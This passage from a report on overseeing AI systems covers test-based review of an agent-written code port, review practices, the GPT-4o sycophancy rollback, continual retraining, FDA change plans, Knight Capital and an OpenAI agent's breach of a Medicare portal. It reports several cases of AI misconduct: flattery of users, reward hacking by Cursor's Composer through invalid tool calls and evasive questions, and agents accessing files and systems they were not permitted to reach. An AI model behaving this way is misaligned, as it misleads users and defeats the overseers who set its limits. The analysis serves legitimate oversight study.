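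A doubling may not mean the same thing at every length, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

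More broadly, Witkin argues that the tasks are unrealistic. METR acknowledges that a program can score all of them, that none involves other agents and that mistakes carry a penalty in very few. Lee points out that in real workplaces, goals change during a project and people may disagree about whether the result is good. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a small, biased sample of people.

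In November 2026, METR published its next round of evaluations, which included much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but were weaker where the work required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

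Sumner estimated the Bun port at about three years of human work. That is very roughly 6,000 hours, or hundreds of times Mythos Preview's horizon. But no agent had to do it all in one go, because Sumner split the port into thousands of small jobs, most of which a compiler or a test could check. A horizon measured on one agent can therefore greatly underestimate what many agents can do on work that divides up like this. The port is little evidence of what they can do on work that doesn't.

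### Tests in place of reading

At an assumed 400 lines an hour, a person would need about 1,340 hours to read the old Bun code. The port added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 2,520 hours, or well over a year of full-time reading. When the agents were writing 1,300 lines a minute, 195 people would have had to read simultaneously to keep up.

Sumner read a lot of the new code alongside the old and checked whether the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, but he relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. These made more than a million checks on each of the three platforms for which he gives figures. The tests are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same ones worked for both the Zig and Rust versions. He reports that the agents did not skip or delete any tests, and that he confirmed the tests were running.

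Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, programmers often insert a check that some condition holds. Bun's Zig version of this check ran in every build, but the Rust version is left out of release builds. In one place, the check contained an instruction the program needed, so developers testing a debug build would not have seen the bug. In another case, an agent left a placeholder number in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit.

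Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests were good enough to justify trusting a million lines that no person had fully reviewed. Andrew Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun's team, so he isn't neutral either, but the regressions support his objection.

Still, the tests for a port don't have to be as thorough as those for a new program. The old version defines what the new one should do, and a bug that both versions share leaves users no worse off. Rust's compiler also catches many of the memory errors that the tests had missed in Zig, although about 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers have to ensure some of the memory safety themselves. So it was reasonable to trust the tests more for the port than for the original, though not completely. Kelley also doubts that Rust deserves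 credit for making Bun faster and smaller, since Zig offered the same kind of optimisation and much of the size reduction came from unrelated engineering. That objection is more about whether the port was worth doing than whether anyone could check it.

Other outsiders were more impressed. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, called the port "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". On 19 July, he examined a released copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the Rust version of Bun inside, which supports Sumner's claim that it was already in wide use. At the time, Bun's own 1.4.0 was available only as a test release. Willison also quotes another developer, Mitchell Hashimoto, who took the port as evidence that software projects are no longer tied to the programming language they started in. None of this independently measures how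 many faults remain.

Programmers have relied on compilers to translate their programs into machine code for decades, and hardly any programmer inspects the result. A compiler applies the same rules every time, so its makers can validate it once and rely on it across millions of programs. Sumner's agents, however, could translate the same pattern differently in two files. Testing therefore had to cover the translated code itself, and another port would need its own tests.

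### What happened to review at one company

Most software work has no old version to compare with, and companies often rely on a colleague to review each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this practice at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that have become part of the main code. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

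Developers who take up AI early may be more productive anyway, so comparing users with non-users would be misleading. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after adoption, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their preferred model has the form

ln(y) = a + m + 0.11 × (uses AI) + 0.025 × ln(1 + AI-written lines so far)

where y is a developer's pull requests in a month, a is that developer's usual level, and m covers anything that affected everyone that month. The 0.11 corresponds to an immediate rise of about 12%. With the amount of AI use seen in April 2026, the two AI terms add up to 0.38, and e^0.38 is 1.46, so AI use went with about 46% more pull requests. The raw figure was higher. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09, but part of that increase was a company-wide trend that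 the researchers could not attribute to AI.

The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

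Combining these percentages with the growth in volume shows roughly what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to have.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore reviewing more than before, and even the number of changes they commented on had gone up. But the number of changes that no person had looked at was about nine times as high.

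Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and authors were not noticeably more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers acknowledge that these measures are weak because they miss defects that surface months later and code that has become harder to maintain. The share of reversals may also have stayed level partly because fewer people were looking for problems.

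The productivity estimate is uncertain too. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster, so some of the association may reflect productivity increasing AI use. Two stricter methods found smaller average effects of adoption, neither significant at the 5% level. The company also put no limits on AI spending and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest, so other companies would probably gain less. But simple counts show the strain on review, however much of the growth AI caused. The company's target was based on merged pull requests, so it included the extra output but not the decline in the number of people checking it.

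### Approving and interrupting

Users can supervise an agent while it works by approving each action or by watching and interrupting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people do this in Claude Code, which by default requires approval for each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's message and the agent stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

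Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve actions one at a time, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption shows only that the user was watching at that moment. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic did not measure how many harmful actions users missed. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the product more to begin with.

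Even users who are asked to approve every action may not check them carefully. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* says users approve 93% of permission prompts, a figure it attributes to Anthropic. But careful users would also approve 93% of prompts if 93% of the proposed actions were sensible. To distinguish careful approval from habit, someone would have to insert bad requests and count how many of them users approve.

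Anthropic also sampled nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents. People were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Overall, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. Claude made these classifications, mostly without people checking the underlying data, and Anthropic could not see its customers' safeguards further downstream. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to reverse.

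### Pushing people out of the loop

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents gradually make people worse at overseeing them. A user has to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's plan, judge each request as an expert would and anticipate side effects, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read. People respond by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. After many harmless requests, users also stop paying close attention to what they approve.

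The longer-term concern goes back to 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to step in when needed. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence of declining skills and attention among people who use AI heavily. Much of it comes from chatbots and older automation, and they describe the evidence on agents as emerging. They want developers to build deliberate pauses into their products, and employers to rotate overseers and preserve their skills.

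A defender of Sumner's method could accept most of this but reply that reading every line was the wrong goal. Anthropic similarly argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. Tests can check behaviour however long the code is, and limits on an agent's tools can rule out the worst actions. People can then review a random sample of the changes. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen changes and finds no faults, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all changes are faulty, assuming the reviewer would notice a fault.

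This reply is fairly convincing for Bun. Version control and limits on the agents made most mistakes recoverable, and the tests covered far more than one person could have read. But sampling measures how common faults are and usually misses rare ones. In a port with 6,502 commits, a fault rate just under 1% would leave about 65 bad commits, and one of them could contain a serious security hole.

The method also needed someone who knew what the code was supposed to do. Sumner had worked on Bun for five years, which presumably helped him recognise empty functions and suspicious comments. If Mitchell and colleagues are right about skills, an engineer who has only supervised agents would be worse at this.

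New software is harder to check this way because its tests don't exist yet. If agents write both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding of what the customer wanted can end up in both, and every test will pass.

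## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: models that change after release

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI restored the previous version within four days. OpenAI had expected the update's effect to be subtle, so it had not announced it. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

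Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by giving answers that look better to the person judging them but are not better. OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

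Users' ratings contributed to the model's bad habits, but the model did not learn from them by itself. OpenAI chose to train on the ratings, tested the result and released it.

### How users' ratings entered the training

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, it fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning. Several reward signals score the model's answers, for instance on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The model's behaviour depends on how much each signal counts.

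The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, including fresher data and changes to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

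An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the two answers earn

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds one third. If two changes each add 0.2 to w, the candid answer still scores higher with either change alone. Together they raise w to 0.4, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI's accounts give no figures like these, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment.

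The timing of feedback probably made the problem worse. People rate an answer moments after reading it, but someone ChatGPT encourages to quit a job may not find out for months whether that was good advice. OpenAI conceded in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### What the tests missed

OpenAI reviewed the update in several ways before release. It ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and safety tests that looked mostly for harm a malicious user could cause. Expert staff talked to the model, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people using the old version.

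The automated tests generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the new model. However, the A/B test relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model's training had just used those ratings as a reward signal. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of good advice would do well in both training and the A/B test. Like Sumner's reviewing agents, the A/B test probably had the same blind spots as the model it was checking.

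Some of the expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for a while. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good, despite the testers' vague objection, and now describes that decision as the wrong call.

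The decision to release the update looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. Testers probably find something odd about many updates that turn out to be fine. To judge the decision fairly, we'd need to know how often their misgivings had been right before, which OpenAI does not report.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored the model over the next two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT places in the context before a conversation. This removed much of the problem. On Monday OpenAI started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

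OpenAI's rollback was quick compared with the response to the sepsis model at Michigan, where the hospital took more than three weeks to pause the alerts. OpenAI could change the model for every user at once because it ran the model on its own computers. DeepSeek could not have recalled R1 in the same way, since anyone can keep a copy of the weights. Restoring the old GPT-4o did not help anyone who had already acted on the new version's advice.

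OpenAI then changed its release process. Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test results are good. OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy and would sometimes let volunteers try a new version before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

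### Four ways behaviour can change

People may call any of the following "learning", but only the first two change the model's weights.

| What changes | Who decides | How fast | Can someone log it? | Can someone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer releases new weights | The developer | Usually weeks or months | Yes, but users may not know | The developer can restore the old version |
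| The developer retrains the model continually on its use | The developer sets the reward and the tests, and users' behaviour supplies the data | Hours | Yes, if the developer keeps each version | Yes, but later versions may have inherited the fault |
| The system stores notes or memories | The model or the user, within the operator's rules | Seconds | Yes, and the notes are usually readable text | Delete the notes |
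| The context is different | The user, the operator or the author of a document the model reads | Immediately | Yes, if the operator stores the whole context | Clear the context or restore the old instructions |

Drift is a separate matter, because the system itself does not change.

Developers usually release new weights on a schedule. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes providers doing this centrally, in cycles of weeks to months rather than after each conversation. For an institution that has validated a model, the main danger is a silent update like the one in April 2025, because the institution's test results then apply to a model it no longer uses and it doesn't know to repeat the tests. US guidance for banks also has to cover vendors that change their models. An institution can avoid the problem if the developer lets it stay on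 a fixed version, although developers eventually retire old versions.

Tests can also miss the effect of stored notes. Suppose an agent that handles refunds has saved the note "the manager doesn't want to hear about refunds under $50". The note changes how the agent behaves from then on, but a test with an empty memory would not reveal the change. Two copies of the same agent can also develop different habits because they have saved different notes. Memory can also interact with training. OpenAI found that in some cases users' stored memories made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

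The Sunday-night repair changed ChatGPT's behaviour for hundreds of millions of people through its system prompt alone, so an auditor who compared the model's weights before and after would have found no difference. A useful log therefore has to include the system prompt and any stored notes as well as the model version.

### Why the weights usually stay fixed

One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a network could do before. Researchers have known about it since at least 1989. A model with two weights is enough to show the cause. Let its output be

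y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, the model correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). Suppose we then train it to give 3 for the input (1, 0). Only w₁ affects that answer, so training raises w₁ to 3. The model now gets the new case right but gives 4 for the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would have satisfied both cases, but training left w₂ unchanged because the old case was no longer in the data. Including some old examples with the new ones, which is called rehearsal, would have led training to 3 and −1.

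O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues tested this on a language model with 4 billion weights (*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, 2026). They trained it on twenty invented facts, one after another. One of these was that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked it new questions about the first nineteen facts. The model answered 1% correctly when the training had repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and 46% when the training had used 24 varied examples per fact, including questions and consequences.

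The researchers also changed how they trained an early fact and the ten facts that followed it. Only the later training made a clear difference. Retention of the first fact was between 44% and 48% when the later facts were taught with varied examples and between 8% and 9% when they were not, regardless of how the first fact was taught. So an update taught with varied examples can still lose its effect if later updates are taught without them.

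Putting the fact in the prompt worked far better. The original model, with no extra training, then got 91% of questions right, though the marking was more lenient. This helps explain why developers rely heavily on context and stored notes for new information.

However, further training does not always cause forgetting. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) continued the training of six models on text from after their original cutoff dates. Five of the six also improved on questions about the earlier period. The paper argues that previous research was too pessimistic because it mostly trained models on unrelated streams of data. Unlike a run of isolated facts, a large, varied body of new text repeats much of what the model already knows, which probably helps the model retain it.

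Changing a model's weights causes a problem even if the model forgets nothing. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main obstacle to learning after release is loss of certification. Test reports, security reviews and approvals all refer to one exact file, and any update creates a different one.

Their method works on models whose developers have rounded the weights to save memory. If the permitted values are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, for example, anything between 0.45 and 0.55 rounds to 0.5. The method might change a weight from 0.5 to 0.53 and store the difference in a separate file. Rounding the result, or removing the extra file, restores the exact weights that someone approved.

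That makes an update easy to reverse, but the updated model still behaves differently from the approved one. Liu and colleagues rightly do not claim that the old validation applies to it. Over one cycle of six updates, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 percentage points, although the updates were unrelated to that test.

### Retraining every few hours

The fastest documented retraining on data from live use seems to be at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next. That would allow 12 to 16 versions a day.

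The model has to learn when to stay quiet as well as what to suggest. Jain gives a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The training method also needs data from the version it is updating, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions to continue training.

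The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), and users had fewer useless ones to ignore.

Tab does one narrow task, but Cursor now trains Composer, a coding agent, in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. A later version, Composer 2.5, rivals OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at coding, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, though it is still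 a specialised model.

Composer also engaged in reward hacking. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask the user questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

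Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and will complain. This is plausible for programming, where code that fails is soon obvious. But the argument depends on the reward capturing what users really want, and GPT-4o's users gave higher ratings to a model that served them worse. Even in programming, an edit may stay in the code because nobody noticed its bug.

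Frequent updates have an advantage for supervision because each one is small. When something breaks, there are fewer possible causes, and the company can go back a few hours instead of several months. But small losses can add up. If each version can score half a percentage point lower than the last and still pass its tests, the score can fall ten points over twenty versions.

Outside validation is much harder at this pace. More than three years passed between the release of Epic's second sepsis model and its first independent test across several health systems. A model that changed every five hours would go through over 5,000 versions in that time. Outsiders could still examine the reward, the tests and the monitoring, but any result for a particular version would be out of date.

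Cursor decides what counts as a reward and which tests a version must pass, so its models do not learn autonomously in the strict sense. But nobody chooses each thing the models learn, and Cursor discovered some of what they had learned only afterwards.

### Experiments in 2026

In October 2026, Google Research published a method in which a model alternates between use and "sleep". While in use, it holds new information in short-term components. During sleep it takes no input, moves that information into new long-term weights, and then practises on examples it has generated. In one experiment, a model trained this way learned several new languages one after another with almost no loss in the earlier ones. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* points out that people set the training rules, contrary to viral claims that the model improves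 itself unsupervised. It also warns that if Google used the method in its products, the models' knowledge could change on a cycle that nobody outside the company would see.

A November preprint comes closer to the popular idea of a model that teaches itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its marked answers to practice mathematics problems, and a programming environment. The model diagnosed its mistakes and edited its weights directly, without the usual training. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

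The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports a more modest result than its title suggests. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew the other five. Three smaller models in the same family either made no edit or damaged themselves. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and nobody had independently repeated the work. The researchers want a person to approve every model produced by such an edit.

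Earlier that month, another group reported that GPT-6 Astra had changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez thought Astra could probably do this only because its training data included similar experiments by people. The models it edited were also thousands of times smaller than Astra. Models already help make their successors in more ordinary ways. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision, according to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

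### Approving changes before they happen

The FDA has been working on this problem for medical devices since at least 2019, when its discussion paper distinguished "locked" algorithms, which give the same result for the same input and do not change with use, from "adaptive" ones, which do change. Chatbots don't fit this distinction well. Even when the weights are fixed, the software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

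FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) draws a more practical distinction between changes that software makes automatically, which the agency calls "continuous learning", and changes that involve human input or review. A manufacturer can seek permission for either kind.

Normally, a manufacturer must make a new submission to the FDA before any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the agency to approve a plan for such changes along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission.

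In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. The approved plan allows the update if the false-alarm rate falls significantly and sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA's example uses letters in place of numbers, but if the original sensitivity were 90% and the margin two percentage points, the manufacturer would have to show that the new version catches at least 88% of cases.

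If the new version detects 1,790 of 2,000 cases in a test, its measured sensitivity is 89.5%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly

0.895 ± 1.96 × √(0.895 × 0.105 / 2,000)

or 88.2% to 90.8%. The whole interval is above 88%, so if false alarms have also fallen enough, the manufacturer can release the update, revise the label and inform users. If the test had covered only 200 cases and the new version had detected 179, the measured sensitivity would be the same, but the interval would start at about 85%. The update would fail because the evidence was too weak.

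The updated device is compared with the original, not the latest version, which prevents many small losses from adding up. Cursor's tests, as Jackson and colleagues describe them, seem to measure losses against the previous version.

In the FDA's second scenario, retraining also lets the software predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but the plan did not cover it, so a new submission is needed. The same applies when software that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays learns to detect a collapsed lung, even if it does both equally well. The FDA reissued its guidance in August 2025, and Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the new version still explains when a change requires a new submission.

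### A plan for a general model

A developer could write much of such a plan for a general model. The plan could name the tests a new version must pass, the share of users who will receive it first, and the results that would trigger a rollback. The developer could also promise to tell users about every change. If OpenAI had done only this in April 2025, institutions would have known to test GPT-4o again.

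The tests are harder to specify. OpenAI would probably have met a plan based on its own release tests, because none of them measured sycophancy. The best warning came from testers who couldn't say exactly what was wrong, and no numerical threshold would capture that. A plan could instead require the developer to investigate any such objection before release, though most of the resulting delays would turn out to be unnecessary. That might be acceptable if updates came every few months, but it could not work if they came every two hours.

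A general model also has no fixed purpose against which to judge a change. Detecting a collapsed lung is clearly a new function for feeding-tube software. A new version of a chatbot may get better at thousands of tasks that nobody listed, and under the FDA's approach many of these improvements could require a new submission. The way people use a model can also change while the model stays the same. OpenAI noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and it had not made this use a focus of its safety work.

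A plan seems feasible for one defined use, such as summarising discharge letters. The software's supplier could specify the acceptable rate of serious omissions and the version to return to if a new one fails. But the supplier would also need to control when the underlying model changes, which the model's developer usually decides. A supplier whose product automatically switched to the new GPT-4o on 25 April could not have kept to such a plan.

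## Knight Capital and the Medicare portal: speed and the time to notice

A system can be fast without learning anything, though explanations of why AI is hard to supervise often mention learning and speed together. In a speech reported in Finadium's *BoE's Breeden targets leveraged crowded trades for scrutiny as AI progresses*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, described AI models as learning and evolving autonomously and at speed. The software that ran up a loss of more than $460 million in about 45 minutes at the US broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 was simple, and its speed explains most of the damage. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website, and the government did not find out for almost three months, a delay that speed does little to explain.

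### Old code on one server

Knight accounted for about a tenth of US share trading at the time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, reconstructed the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in an order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Knight had to update the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors that began on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never removed its code.

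Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders for as long as it ran.

The update should have replaced Power Peg on all eight of the router's servers. Knight installed it in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one server. No written procedure required a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

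The mistake produced warnings before it did any damage. From about 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When the market opened at 9.30, orders with the flag set reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. Over the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, almost 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold without owning. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

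Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening but could not quickly tell where these came from. Their risk-monitoring tool sent no alerts, did not show the limits that applied, and became slow and inaccurate when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there as well.

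### Limits that act faster than people

At 1,500 trades a second, only a computer can check each order before it goes out. The SEC's market access rule had required such checks since 2011. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would put a customer or the whole firm over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also catch orders that have a suspicious price or size or look like duplicates.

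The rule leaves the exact limits to the broker. With invented numbers, a broker's software might release an order only if all of these conditions hold:

```
price is within 5% of the current market price
size is no more than 10,000 shares
shares already traded + shares on order + size ≤ customer's order
value of all positions and open orders + price × size ≤ firm's limit
```

Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares. The router has already bought 600 and has orders out for the other 400. If it tries to order 100 more, the total would come to 1,100, so the software blocks the order. It can do this without identifying the cause, which might be old code, a typing mistake or a stolen password.

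Knight had some checks on orders before they reached the router, but nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. A price cap did not apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The account where the unwanted positions collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order.

Knight built up positions of about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, orders would have hit a working $2 million limit in about a second. A limit that tight might have interrupted normal business, but even a $100 million limit for the whole firm would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds. If the loss had been the same proportion of the positions, it would have been about $7 million. Trading was probably slower at first, when only one server was at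 fault, so the limit might have taken longer to reach, but the loss would still have been about the same.

An earlier accident at Knight shows the benefit of limits that work whatever the cause of an error. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider more broadly whether the firm could block erroneous orders, and the SEC criticised this narrow response.

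The SEC's market access rule did not prevent the failure either. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule's requirements. It had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the agency's announcement, *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule* (2013).

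Pre-trade limits apply to one broker at a time, while market-wide circuit breakers halt all share trading. US exchanges introduced these breakers after the stock market crash of October 1987. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A fall of 20% ends trading until the next day.

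A market-wide circuit breaker would have done little to stop Knight's router, because it was buying some stocks and selling others, which pushed prices in both directions. Separate rules now pause trading in a single stock when its price moves too far too quickly.

These limits are possible because a trading program affects the market mainly by sending orders, and every order has a price and a size. A supervisor can therefore set limits on orders without predicting how the program will go wrong.

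### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its online statistics portal gives researchers combined figures that do not identify patients. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on questions about Australian medical spending when the model opened non-public files on the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes much of what followed, based on documents the government gave to parliament.

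| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. (18 June in the US) | The agent opens non-public files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the e-mail, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline |
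| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 24 September | The government announces it |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney |

OpenAI was not watching for the incident in June and found it later, during a review of past incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company was conducting the review because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a US technology firm, in July. The review covered billions of agent runs.

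The known harm was small. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. It says the information the agent did access included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The government also called the impact relatively minor.

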